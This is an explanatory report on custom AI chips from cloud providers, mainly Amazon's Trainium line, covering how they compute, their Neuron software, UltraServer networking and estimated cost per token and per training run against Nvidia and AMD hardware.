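# Custom AI chips from cloud providers and the concentration of computing power for frontier AI

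## What are custom AI accelerators, and who makes them?

A custom AI accelerator is a computer chip that a cloud or AI company designs, alone or with a partner, to train and run AI models, at first only in its own data centers. The best known are Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia. Microsoft has the Maia family, and Meta has MTIA. All four companies also buy graphics processing units (GPUs), the general-purpose AI chips that come mainly from Nvidia. They own a large share of the world's computing power for AI and rent some of it to the developers of the most capable models. Their chips therefore affect both the cost of building AI and who controls the machines it runs on.

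### What an accelerator computes

An accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models much faster than a general-purpose processor can. Most of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication. A language model consists of parameters, billions of numbers arranged in large grids, or matrices. To process a token (a word or a piece of one), the computer turns it into a list of numbers and multiplies the list by one grid after another. Multiplying a list of 4,096 numbers by a 4,096-by-4,096 grid takes about 34 million operations, because each number in the result needs 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. A large model has hundreds of such grids. The numbers in each result do not depend on one another, so a chip can compute them at the same time. An accelerator therefore devotes much of its area to thousands of small units that only multiply and add.

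One such addition or multiplication is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOPs measure an amount of work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed. As a rule of thumb, a model needs two FLOPs for each parameter it uses to process a token. According to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026), Amazon Ergo, which Amazon released in December 2026, has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion of them for any one token. Each token therefore takes roughly 110 billion FLOPs.

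Training sets the model's parameters. The computer runs text through the model, measures how far its predictions are off, works backward to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training takes around six FLOPs per parameter per token, over trillions of tokens. Inference runs the finished model to produce output, without changing the parameters. Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, splits inference into two phases. In "prefill", the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In "decode", it produces the answer one token at a time and must read from memory again for each one, so memory speed matters more than arithmetic speed.

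Training and inference overlap. Much recent training is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well, and generating those attempts is inference. The two jobs also differ in their demands on software. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, point out that researchers who train models keep trying new designs and need a chip that can run all of them, whereas the models in service change slowly.

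### How a custom chip differs from a GPU

Nvidia first built GPUs to draw pictures, which also requires doing the same small calculation for many points at once. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) traces the AI hardware the company has added since 2017: units for matrix arithmetic, then hardware for moving blocks of data around the chip, then a special memory for intermediate results. Nvidia has also removed much of the graphics hardware from its data center models. A modern data center GPU is therefore close to being a specialized AI chip, and "general-purpose" now refers largely to the range of programs it can run and customers who can buy it. Amazon's engineers, by contrast, designed Trainium around blocks of matrix data from the start.

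The gap between custom chips and Nvidia's has been widest in software. Nvidia spent years building CUDA, the programming system that most AI developers know. Chen and Patel tested Trainium3 for several weeks in autumn 2026. They liked it but hit bugs, and they judged its software far less mature than CUDA. Switching to Trainium also takes effort. According to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026), the startup Reactor began moving one model to Trainium in March and had it running within a couple of months, with help from Amazon staff and many AI agents. Reactor still does most of its work on Nvidia hardware.

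AI developers usually rent custom accelerators rather than buy them. They rent from a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power in its data centers. Amazon rents out its chips through Amazon Web Services (AWS), where a customer picks an "instance", meaning a server or a share of one, and pays by the hour. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Inf2 Instances* lists prices from $0.76 an hour for one Inferentia2 chip to $12.98 for twelve, before discounts for long commitments. The largest data center owners are called hyperscalers, which in this report means Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Meta is included because of the size of its data centers, although it built them mainly for its own services.

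Because so many kinds of AI chip are in use, the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. The research organization Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100 GPU, by comparing each chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers, a compact format common in AI work. An H100 reaches just under 2 petaFLOP/s, or 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Amazon gives 362 petaFLOP/s for a system of 144 Trainium3 chips, or about 2.5 per chip, so one Trainium3 counts as about 1.3 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI warns that such conversions are approximate. They ignore differences in memory and software, and they fit training better than inference because arithmetic speed usually limits training.

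### Five families of chips

Google was first, and began using the TPU in its own data centers in 2015 before announcing it in 2016. The first generation could only do inference. The second, in 2017, could also train models, and Google began renting TPUs to cloud customers in 2018. In April 2026 it announced the eighth generation, which has one chip for training (TPU 8t) and another for inference (TPU 8i).

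Meta and Microsoft started later. Meta presented MTIA, a chip for ranking and recommending posts and advertisements, in May 2023. In March 2026 it described a series of four more chips that extends to generative AI. Microsoft announced Maia 100 in November 2023 and Maia 200, a chip for inference, in January 2026. Both companies produce far fewer of their own chips than Google and Amazon do, so few that Epoch AI leaves these chips out of its count of AI chips by owner.

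Amazon started making custom chips by buying Annapurna Labs, a small Israeli chip design firm, in 2015 for a reported $350 million. Erlichman (2026) says in *Inside the lab where Amazon is taking on Nvidia* that the deal barely made the news. Annapurna's engineers went on to design Amazon's AI chips, as well as Graviton, a general-purpose processor, and Nitro, which handles networking and security in AWS servers. The AI chips began as two separate lines, Inferentia for inference and, a few years later, Trainium for training.

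| Chip | Available from | Purpose | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferentia | 2019 | Inference | For rent (Inf1 instances), as legacy hardware |
| Trainium | 2022 | Training | For rent (Trn1) |
| Inferentia2 | 2023 | Inference | For rent (Inf2) |
| Trainium2 | 2024 | Training and inference | For rent (Trn2) |
| Trainium3 | 2025 | Training and inference | For rent (Trn3) |
| Trainium3SR | 2026 | Fast inference | Limited preview |
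| Trainium4 | Second half of 2027 | Training and inference | Planned |

The date for Trainium4 comes from 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a Chinese report on Amazon's December conference. Amazon aims for Trainium4 to compute ten times as fast as Trainium3 and read its memory five times as fast. A year earlier, the targets were six times the computing speed and four times the memory speed.

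### What became of Inferentia

Despite its name, Amazon's Trainium is now used for inference as well as training. Amazon presented Trainium2 as built for both when it launched the chip in December 2024, and much of the inference work it had made Inferentia for has since moved to Trainium. Chen and Patel report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, serves its users partly from Trainium2 and Trainium3, and Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers use ready-made models, also runs on Trainium3. Trainium3SR goes further toward inference by pairing Trainium3, which handles prefill, with a second chip that handles decode and keeps its data in on-chip memory. Dotson reports that Ergo runs at 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the pair.

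The size of current models explains much of the shift. The largest Inf2 server has 384 gigabytes of accelerator memory, too little for Ergo, whose parameters would take up 550 gigabytes even at half a byte each. AWS still advertises Inf2 for models with "hundreds of billions of parameters", which was a high limit by 2023 standards.

Amazon still offered Inferentia in August 2026, when a software announcement listed both Inf1 and Inf2 among the available instances (AWS, 2026). In *Inf1 installation (legacy)*, AWS advises customers to choose Inf1, which uses the older chip, only if they already have models running on it or have a specific cost reason. AWS has also frozen that chip's driver, the program that lets a server control it, at an old version that gets only security patches.

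Inferentia2 is better supported, though not by as much as its sales page implies. In the same Inf1 notice, AWS recommends Inf2 for new projects and promises "active development". Yet it has dropped support on Inf2 for TensorFlow, one of the standard AI programming frameworks. In June 2026, it also moved the established way of running models on Inf2 in PyTorch, the framework most AI developers use, into maintenance mode, where it fixes only critical faults (AWS, *Torch/XLA support for Inference on Inf2 and Trn1 instances*, 2026). The replacements that AWS (2026) released between July and November run on Trainium2 and Trainium3. A customer with a modest model can still rent Inferentia2 cheaply, but someone choosing a chip for the next several years would have little reason to pick it.

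### From design to finished chip

No cloud company makes a chip by itself. Its engineers decide on the architecture, such as how many arithmetic units and how much memory a chip has, and how chips connect to each other. At Amazon, Annapurna does this work. Xie and colleagues note that since December 2025 Annapurna has belonged to a division that is separate from AWS and has its own profit and loss account. Amazon says that it designs its chips "in lockstep with the teams building frontier AI models". It does so because a chip takes years to develop, and its designers have to guess what models will look like when it arrives.

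The engineers write the logic in a specialized programming language and simulate it at length, because a mistake found after manufacturing can delay the chip by months. The next step is physical design, which determines where billions of transistors and the wires between them go. Many cloud companies bring in a design partner at this stage. Broadcom has worked with Google on the TPU and with Meta on MTIA, and Marvell has worked with Amazon on Trainium. These partners provide ready-made circuits, such as the high-speed links between chips, and experience in getting a design into production. How much they do varies from chip to chip. AI has also begun to do some of the work. 凤凰网 reports that Amazon had a group of AI agents run hundreds of experiments in parallel on power use for Trainium4. The agents finished months' worth of work in under a week and made one important training circuit 30%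 more energy-efficient.

The finished design goes to a manufacturer, nearly always the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which builds up the circuits layer by layer on silicon wafers. Erlichman toured Annapurna's premises in Austin, Texas, and found no clean rooms; TSMC fabricates the chips at its plants in Taiwan. Trainium3 was the first Amazon chip to use TSMC's 3-nanometer process, a recent generation of manufacturing that fits more transistors into the same area.

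An accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data over thousands of parallel connections. SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States supply almost all of it. A packaging plant, often TSMC's own, mounts the processor and the memory stacks on a common base. After testing, the packages go onto boards, the boards into servers, and the servers into racks that the cloud company has usually designed as well.

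### Why companies design their own

Companies say they design their own chips mainly to cut costs. Nvidia sells its GPUs for much more than they cost to make, and a company that designs its own chip keeps that margin. Xie and colleagues apply an old line from Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, to the company's chip business: "your margin is my opportunity." But the company must also pay for the design, which costs the same whether it makes a thousand chips or a million. If the design costs F, each chip costs c to make, and a GPU that does the same work costs p, the company saves money only after F/(p − c) chips. This favors the very largest buyers, as does the time it takes to develop a chip. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, told Fortune (2025) that if Annapurna had begun its AI chips five years later, Amazon would still be years away from a finished product.

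Cloud companies also build their own chips to depend less on Nvidia. A company without its own chip has to accept Nvidia's prices and delivery dates, and in a shortage it gets only as many GPUs as Nvidia allots. An in-house chip gives it a second source of supply and more bargaining power.

Custom chips make cloud companies only partly independent of Nvidia. Nvidia's GPUs are also made at TSMC, so a cloud company that switches to its own design still competes with Nvidia for the same factories and memory. TechSpot reports that Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's chip division, named getting enough supply from TSMC as the main challenge for Trainium. Amazon also still buys from Nvidia. Its cloud chief, Matt Garman, said at the December 2026 conference that AWS already had the world's largest fleet of Nvidia GPUs and would add two million more over the next two years (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent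 CEO Keynote*). Many AWS customers have written their software for Nvidia's chips and ask to rent them.

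## How does a chip like Trainium train and run a model?

A Trainium3 chip runs a model by repeatedly moving a block of the model's parameters, or weights, from memory to its arithmetic units and multiplying the block by data. Training is mostly the same work, but the chips have to store more numbers and exchange far more data with each other. A chip gets closer to its top speed when it does more computation with each block before fetching the next.

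### One multiplication, step by step

A Trainium3 has eight identical cores and 144 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory beside them. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI* describes two much smaller and faster memories inside each core. The 32-megabyte SBUF holds the data the core is working on, and the 2-megabyte PSUM collects results. The arithmetic happens in the tensor engine, a square of 128 by 128 units that multiply and add.

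Suppose a prompt of 512 tokens reaches a layer with a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the same size as in the earlier example. At one byte each, the weights take up about 17 megabytes. Each of the eight cores can handle 512 of the grid's columns, or about 2 megabytes of weights. Copying circuits bring each core's share from high-bandwidth memory into SBUF.

The core then works through its share in tiles, blocks small enough for the tensor engine. A tile has 512 rows and 128 columns, and the core loads it into the array with four weights in each unit. The weights stay there while the prompt streams past, one token per clock cycle. Each unit multiplies its four weights by four of the token's numbers and adds the products to a running total that passes from unit to unit. Engineers call the array systolic because data moves through it in regular beats. The core reads each weight once and uses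 it for all 512 tokens, which reduces memory traffic.

Streaming 512 tokens past one tile takes 512 cycles, or about 213 nanoseconds at 2.4 billion cycles a second. The chip's headline speed can be calculated from the same figures. Each core has 16,384 units, each doing four multiplications and four additions per cycle, so it performs 315 trillion operations a second. All eight cores together reach 2.52 petaFLOP/s.

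The partial sums that leave the array cover only 512 of each token's 4,096 numbers, so the core repeats the step with seven more tiles. PSUM adds each new set to the ones already there. Then the core moves on to the next 128 columns. The multiplication is complete after 32 tiles, or about 7 microseconds.

The inputs are 8-bit numbers, but the array adds up the products in 32-bit precision so that rounding errors do not pile up. Eight bits also cover only a narrow range of values, so in MXFP8, the format that Trainium3 uses, each group of 32 neighboring numbers shares a scale factor, which the tensor engine applies as it multiplies.

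Each core has three more engines for the operations a model needs between multiplications. Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025), in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, describe a vector engine for operations that combine many inputs, a scalar engine for functions of a single number, and a programmable engine that runs ordinary C++ code. All three can work while the tensor engine processes another tile, but a slow step in any of them can still hold up the whole core. Attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, needs many exponentials, and in Trainium3 Amazon made the vector engine four times as fast at computing them. Nvidia ran into the same bottleneck and doubled the speed of its exponential unit in Blackwell Ultra.

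### Planned data movement instead of threads

A GPU programmer divides a job into small pieces spread across thousands of threads. Circuits on the GPU choose which groups of threads to run while the program is running. When one group is waiting for memory, another runs in its place, so a program can run reasonably well even if nobody has planned every transfer. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* explains that a Trainium core leaves this coordination to the compiler, the program that translates a developer's code into instructions for the chip. The compiler has to schedule in advance where and when each tile moves, and the array sits idle if a tile arrives too late.

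In return, Amazon gets simpler control circuits and more predictable timing. One benefit Chen and colleagues measured is that Trainium3 reached its full memory speed even with small transfers, which they could not achieve on Nvidia's GPUs. They also concede that the design used to make software a "humongous challenge".

Advance planning is hardest where the work depends on the data. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which much of each layer is split into separate blocks called experts, and the model sends each token to only a few of them. Nobody knows which ones until the model runs. On older Trainium chips, software had to rearrange the tokens in memory first or issue a separate instruction for each irregularly placed piece. Trainium3 can gather scattered pieces in a single instruction. AWS opened this feature to kernel programmers in July 2026, after the hardware was already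 out.

Like Trainium, Google's TPU relies on a compiler to plan the work and has a few large cores with systolic arrays, whereas a GPU has many small matrix units. Patel and colleagues think that large cores suit generative AI because they use less of the chip for control. Amazon and Google have both had trouble making a chip with several cores look like one device to the programmer. Google's first three TPU generations did not offer that option, and Google dropped it in the seventh. Nvidia's additions since 2017 have made GPUs more like both chips, but CUDA programmers can still use threads when a calculation does not fit neatly into tiles.

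### Arithmetic intensity

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations a workload performs for each byte it fetches from memory. Every chip has a break-even value, which is its arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth (the rate at which it can read). Below that value the arithmetic units wait for memory. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) gives 2.52 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic and 4.9 terabytes a second, so for Trainium3:

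(2.52 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second) ÷ (4.9 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes per second) ≈ 514 operations per byte

The architecture guide puts the bandwidth at 4.7 terabytes a second, which would raise the result to about 536.

Reading the 17 megabytes of weights in the example takes 3.4 microseconds. Multiplying them by 512 tokens takes 6.8 microseconds, so memory keeps up easily. With a single token, the arithmetic takes only 13 nanoseconds but the reading still takes 3.4 microseconds, and the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time. In general, each one-byte weight needs one multiplication and one addition per token. The intensity is therefore twice the number of tokens that share a read:

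| Tokens per read of the weights | Operations per byte | Highest possible share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 32 | 6% |
| 64 | 128 | 25% |
| 128 | 256 | 50% |
| 257 or more | 514 or more | 100% |

A prompt of a few hundred tokens passes the threshold by itself, because all its tokens are known at the start and can go through each layer together. It still passes when the byte count includes inputs and results as well as weights. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens, the example layer does about 2,000 operations per byte counted this way.

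In decode, each token depends on the one before it, so the chip can compute only one token of a user's answer each time it reads the weights. Providers therefore batch requests, so the chip reads a block of weights once and uses it to compute the next token of many users' answers. Based on the table, Trainium3 would need about 257 simultaneous requests to use its full computing capacity.

Real models often need more than that. Amazon's Ergo model sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share, according to Xie and colleagues. Each of the 256 receives about one token in 32, so a batch would need some 8,200 tokens for each to receive 257. Batching also doesn't reduce the reading required for the key-value cache, the stored record of earlier tokens that attention uses at each step. Every request has its own cache, which the chip must read separately, and in long conversations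 this can become most of the reading.

Developers can also raise the intensity directly. Patel and colleagues describe storing weights in 4 bits and expanding them to 8 bits on the chip, which halves both the bytes per weight and the batch size a chip needs. Another method is speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them together, much as it processes a short prompt. The model-serving software that AWS released for Trainium2 and Trainium3 in July 2026 includes one form of speculative decoding.

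### A separate chip for writing answers

Batching makes better use of the chip, but it does not make any one user's answer appear faster. Ergo uses 55 billion parameters for each token, which take up 27.5 gigabytes at half a byte each. A single Trainium3, if it could hold the whole model, could read that much about 180 times a second, so without speculative decoding no user could get more than about 180 tokens a second, however fast the chip did the arithmetic.

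Several chips can share the reading, but then they have to exchange results at every layer. NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3* puts the delay between chips at just under 10 microseconds. At that delay, a model with 60 layers and two exchanges per layer would spend about 1.2 milliseconds of each pass waiting, which limits it to about 830 passes a second even if reading took no time. Slow output matters most for AI agents, which may write thousands of tokens before they finish a task, because each step has to wait for the one before it.

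Amazon announced Trainium3SR in December 2026 to raise this limit. Its decode chip keeps data in static random-access memory (SRAM), which sits on the same piece of silicon as the arithmetic units. Dotson compares fetching data from ordinary memory to going down the street for the mail, while SRAM is "attached to the house". But SRAM takes up far more chip area per byte. All the SBUF on a Trainium3 adds up to 256 megabytes, less than one five-hundredth of the chip's high-bandwidth memory, and Ergo's weights would fill the SBUF of about 2,000 such chips. To hold a useful part of a large model in SRAM, a chip has to give up many of its arithmetic units. That works for decode, which leaves most of them idle anyway. Prefill needs them, so it stays on Trainium3.

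This division adds a step, because after one chip processes the prompt, it must send the key-value cache to the other before the answer can begin. AWS already had software for this, since its customers could assign prefill and decode to separate groups of ordinary Trainium chips. Patel and colleagues report that Amazon chose a transfer library from Nvidia so that an Nvidia GPU could also process the prompt and a Trainium chip could generate the answer.

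### What training adds

Training usually has enough arithmetic intensity because each step processes many thousands of tokens at once, but storage and communication are difficult. The backward pass computes each parameter's gradient, which measures its effect on the error, and an optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the parameters. Common optimizers keep two running averages per parameter, one of the gradient and one of its square, so that a single unusual batch does not change the model too much.

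Training typically takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter: 2 for the working copy, 2 for the gradient, 4 for a more precise copy and 8 for the averages. Ergo in use needs only half a byte per parameter. Training a model with Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters would take 17.6 terabytes, more than the combined memory of 120 Trainium3 chips, not counting the intermediate results that the backward pass needs.

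The chips that share a model must then exchange data constantly. If they split a single grid of weights, they have to combine partial results in every layer. If they hold different experts, they send tokens to one another and collect the outputs. Developers usually also train several copies of the model on different text. At each step the copies must average their gradients, about 2.2 terabytes for a model of that size. A training step ends only when the slowest chip has finished, so one faulty connection can slow thousands of chips.

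Trainium3 has separate circuits for communication between chips. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* lists 16 communication cores among them. Nvidia and AMD GPUs use the same cores for communication and arithmetic, and Patel and colleagues say that only the most advanced users balance the two well. Trainium3 can also send data directly from one chip's SBUF to another's. It can add arriving numbers to a sum already in memory, the basic operation in averaging gradients.

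For many researchers, though, Trainium3's arithmetic is no faster than Trainium2's. Amazon doubled the speed in 8-bit formats but left the 16-bit format BF16 almost unchanged, at 671 teraFLOP/s against 667. Patel and colleagues note that Anthropic can train in 8 bits, while the average practitioner only knows how to train in BF16. They also see a risk in the chip's limited 4-bit support, because some leading developers already use Nvidia's 4-bit format for the forward pass in training. Trainium3 has no hardware for that format, and it runs the 4-bit format it does support no faster than 8-bit.

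### The UltraServer

Amazon groups Trainium3 chips into UltraServers, in which up to 144 chips can work almost like one large accelerator. Together, the 144 chips have 20.7 terabytes of memory and 706 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The training data for a model of Ergo's size would just fit in that memory. The machine fills two liquid-cooled racks. Each rack holds ten trays of switches, which pass data between the chips, and 18 trays that each contain four Trainium3 chips and one Graviton processor.

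The switches are new. In a Trainium2 UltraServer, Amazon connected each of the 64 chips directly to its neighbors in a four-by-four-by-four block, so data for a distant chip had to pass through others on the way. This layout works well when chips exchange data in regular patterns. But in a mixture-of-experts model, any chip may need to send tokens to any other, and Patel and colleagues explain that the direct links become congested as batches grow.

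AWS calls the new network an "all-to-all fabric", but in its first version some routes are longer than others because the switches had too few ports to reach every chip. Patel and colleagues count one switch between some pairs of chips in a rack, three between others, and four steps to most chips in the second rack. Only 16 of each chip's 144 working data lanes lead to that second rack. Programmers who want top speed therefore have to consider which chip holds which part of the model. Amazon planned to install larger switches later to shorten the routes. Mixture-of-experts models also need to exchange uneven amounts of data between chips, and AWS released software that does this across both racks only in October 2026.

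Most customers may never use the 144-chip version. Patel and colleagues expected Amazon to put most of its 2026 chips into a 64-chip air-cooled version, which fits into data centers without liquid cooling.

To train the largest models, Amazon connects many UltraServers into clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. Most chips have only 25 gigabytes a second (200 gigabits) of bandwidth to the outside network, compared with about 1,150 gigabytes a second in each direction within their UltraServer. Developers therefore try to keep the layer-by-layer exchanges inside one UltraServer and use the outside network for traffic that can wait, such as averaging gradients.

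### The Neuron software and the work of porting

Amazon's software for Trainium is called Neuron. A developer typically describes a model in PyTorch as a series of operations on matrices. The Neuron compiler cuts the matrices into tiles, assigns each operation to an engine and schedules the data transfers. How well it does this largely determines how fast the model runs.

Developers who want more speed can write their own kernels, short programs that carry out one operation such as attention. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers* describes the Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI), which gives programmers control over the chip's instructions, memory and timing. According to Amazon's own figures from December 2025, reported by Patel and colleagues, training in BF16 with the compiler alone reached 43% of the chip's peak speed on ordinary models and 20–30% on mixtures of experts. With hand-written kernels,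 it reached about 60% and over 40%, respectively. On an ordinary model, a team that can write good kernels would thus get about 40% more training out of the same chips. Kernels written for CUDA do not run on Trainium, so a team that depends on them has to find replacements in Amazon's library or rewrite them for tiles.

Until recently, even basic PyTorch programs needed changes to run on Trainium. Amazon relied on PyTorch/XLA, which recorded operations and compiled them in batches, while PyTorch users expect each operation to run as soon as the program reaches it. Developers had to insert special commands into their training code and could not use PyTorch's standard tools for spreading a model across many chips. The replacement, TorchNeuron, makes Trainium an ordinary PyTorch device. It can run operations one by one for research and debugging, or compile larger pieces of a model for speed.

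When Amazon launched Trainium3 in December 2025, it promised that developers could use the chip "without changing a single line of model code". TorchNeuron, Amazon's tool for running PyTorch code on Trainium, was still in private beta later that month (AWS, 2025). Amazon released the public beta and the source code on October 19, 2026. *Amazon challenges Nvidia's software advantage with new tool* (Bishop, 2026) reports that TorchNeuron runs PyTorch code after a basic configuration change.

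Chen and Patel, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, tested that promise in their autumn trial of Trainium3, using TorchNeuron and TorchTitan, a standard PyTorch package for training large models. They write that, in principle, most programs only need "cuda" replaced with "neuron" where the code names the device. They preferred Amazon's profiler, a tool that shows what each part of the chip is doing, to Nvidia's and AMD's. Because the trial was short and specialists ran it, the "couple of bugs" they hit are a poor guide to how often an ordinary team would get stuck or how long a large training run would last between failures. The trial does suggest that the basic design now works and that Amazon mainly lacks the years of use that have exposed faults in CUDA.

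Trainium's software is still immature. According to AWS's release notes, the October version changed the default 8-bit format in one matrix multiplication routine, which changes the numerical results without raising an error. It also changed how it converts large integers to small ones. In the next release, AWS will end support for inference through PyTorch/XLA on Trainium2 and Trainium3, so teams that ported their models early will have to port them again.

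The way Trainium3's memory is divided can also surprise newcomers. At launch, the software presented each chip as at least four separate devices with at most 36 gigabytes each. A researcher whose experiment fills one 80-gigabyte H100 would have to split it across these devices, although the chip has 144 gigabytes in total. Patel and colleagues wrote that Amazon planned to offer the whole chip as one device in mid-2026, and that Anthropic's engineers preferred the finer division because it gave them more control.

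AI agents are making it easier to port models to Trainium. Chen and Patel credit them with some of the Neuron team's rapid progress, and in August 2026 AWS released instructions that let a coding agent convert a published model for Trainium from start to finish. Perloff reports in *Amazon’s Nvidia Alternative Starts Winning Over AI Developers* that the improved software has led smaller developers to consider moving more of their work. Moving an existing model is the easier case, however, because developers can check the converted model's outputs against the original's. A research team that invents a new kind of layer has no such reference, and on Trainium it is also more likely to need an operation that has no fast kernel yet.

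### Trainium4

Amazon's December 2026 targets for Trainium4 are ten times the arithmetic speed of Trainium3 and five times the memory bandwidth. This would double the break-even intensity to about 1,030 operations per byte. To keep its arithmetic units busy, a chip would need to process about 510 tokens each time it reads the weights if each weight takes one byte, or about 257 if each takes half a byte, the same as Trainium3 with one-byte weights. Part of the tenfold gain probably comes from faster 4-bit arithmetic, which Trainium3 lacks. Because decode depends on bandwidth, it would still run up to five times as fast as on Trainium3. But it would leave a larger share of the arithmetic capacity idle, which strengthens the case for separate decode chips.

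Patel and colleagues expected Trainium4 to have twice Trainium3's memory capacity, in eight stacks of the next generation of high-bandwidth memory. Amazon has said it is designing the chip to support NVLink Fusion, Nvidia's technology for connecting other companies' chips to its own high-speed network. Trainium and GPU servers could then use the same rack design. According to Patel and colleagues, Amazon is also preparing a version that uses UALink, an open alternative. They consider the Nvidia version more likely to be late because it needs an extra connecting chip and help from Nvidia's engineers.

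## How much do custom chips save?

In the best independent test so far, running AI coding agents cost about half as much per token on Amazon's Trainium3 as on Nvidia's GB300, for a company that owned the hardware. Customers who rent Trainium may get only part of that saving. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, cost less per token than either. There is far less public evidence about the cost of training.

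### Cost per token

A chip's hourly cost matters only in relation to the work it does in that hour. For inference:

cost per million tokens = (hourly cost per chip ÷ tokens per chip-hour) × 1,000,000

For a company that owns its chips, the hourly cost is the total cost of ownership. It includes the purchase price, spread over the chip's life, and the chip's share of power, cooling, networking, building and staff.

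SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark, InferenceX, that measures both halves of the fraction. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar* puts a GB300 at $2.31 an hour for a hyperscaler. The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra generation and works in racks of 72 GPUs. Running GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model with 744 billion parameters, each GPU handled about 37 million tokens an hour while each user received 168 tokens a second:

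($2.31 ÷ 37,300,000) × 1,000,000 ≈ $0.062 per million tokens

A Trainium3 costs its owner about $1.05 an hour on the same estimates, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026). It would match the GB300's cost per token at 17 million tokens an hour. If poor software limited it to 12 million, each million tokens would cost almost $0.09, more than on the GB300, even though the Trainium3 costs less than half as much per hour.

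AMD's MI355X costs $1.50 an hour, a third less than Nvidia's GB300, but it can cost more per token. At 140 tokens a second per user, SemiAnalysis calculates a cost of $0.22 per million tokens for the MI355X and $0.04 for the GB300, which handled nearly eight times as many tokens an hour. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* attributes the gap to the current state of AMD's software and adds that, at a similar speed, even free AMD chips would not close it.

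### Cost of training

For training, the useful measure is the cost of one FLOP:

cost per FLOP = hourly cost per chip ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real workload achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

Suppose a developer trains a model that uses 55 billion parameters per token, like Amazon's Ergo, on 10 trillion tokens. At six FLOPs per parameter per token, the run takes 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs. Trainium3 peaks at 2.52 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, and 3DTested puts Blackwell Ultra at nearly twice that, or about 5 petaFLOP/s. In 16-bit arithmetic, the GB300 runs at about half its 8-bit speed and Trainium3 at about a quarter, or 0.67 petaFLOP/s. The utilization figures below are assumptions.

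| Chip | Number format | Utilization | Cost of the run to the chips' owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 8-bit | 40% | $1.06 million |
| Trainium3 | 8-bit | 40% | $0.95 million |
| Trainium3 | 8-bit | 30% | $1.27 million |
| GB300 | 16-bit | 40% | $2.12 million |
| Trainium3 | 16-bit | 40% | $3.59 million |

At equal utilization in 8-bit, Trainium3 is only 10% cheaper, because it costs less than half as much per hour but is half as fast. The advantage disappears if its utilization falls from 40% to 36%. Hand-written kernels change utilization by more than that, so the quality of a team's kernels can easily determine which chip is cheaper. A team that trains in 16-bit would pay about 70% more on Trainium3 even at equal utilization.

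These sums cover one uninterrupted run. A real project also pays for failed runs, restarts and many smaller experiments.

### Where the savings come from

Most of the difference in hourly cost comes from the purchase price. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium3 chip costs $20,000 to $25,000, against about $53,000 for Nvidia's GB200, the predecessor of the GB300, according to TechSpot. Spread over five years of continuous use, that difference comes to between 64 and 75 cents an hour, compared with the 81-cent difference between SemiAnalysis's estimates of total hourly cost ($1.05 and $1.86).

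The GB200 GPU is also faster, however, at about 5 petaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. Per petaFLOP/s, Trainium3 costs about $7,900 to $9,900 and the GB200 about $10,600, so the price gap shrinks from more than half to between 6% and 25%. Amazon has not yet sold Trainium3 to outsiders, so there is no market price to check the estimate against.

Part of the price difference is Nvidia's profit margin. Xie and colleagues write that Amazon's competitors in the chip market charge "huge markups". The rest reflects manufacturing costs, since a GPU with twice the arithmetic speed costs more to make. Amazon still pays the margins of TSMC, the memory makers and its design partners for its own chips.

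Amazon also saves on the system around the chip, for example with the air-cooled UltraServer. SemiAnalysis described Amazon's aim for Trainium3 as the "fastest time to market at the lowest TCO" (total cost of ownership). But a cheaper system can cost more per token. Nvidia's B300 is nearly the same GPU as the GB300, but it comes in a smaller server and costs $2.26 an hour, five cents less. At 168 tokens a second per user, the B300's tokens still cost about a third more because fewer GPUs can share the work over fast links.

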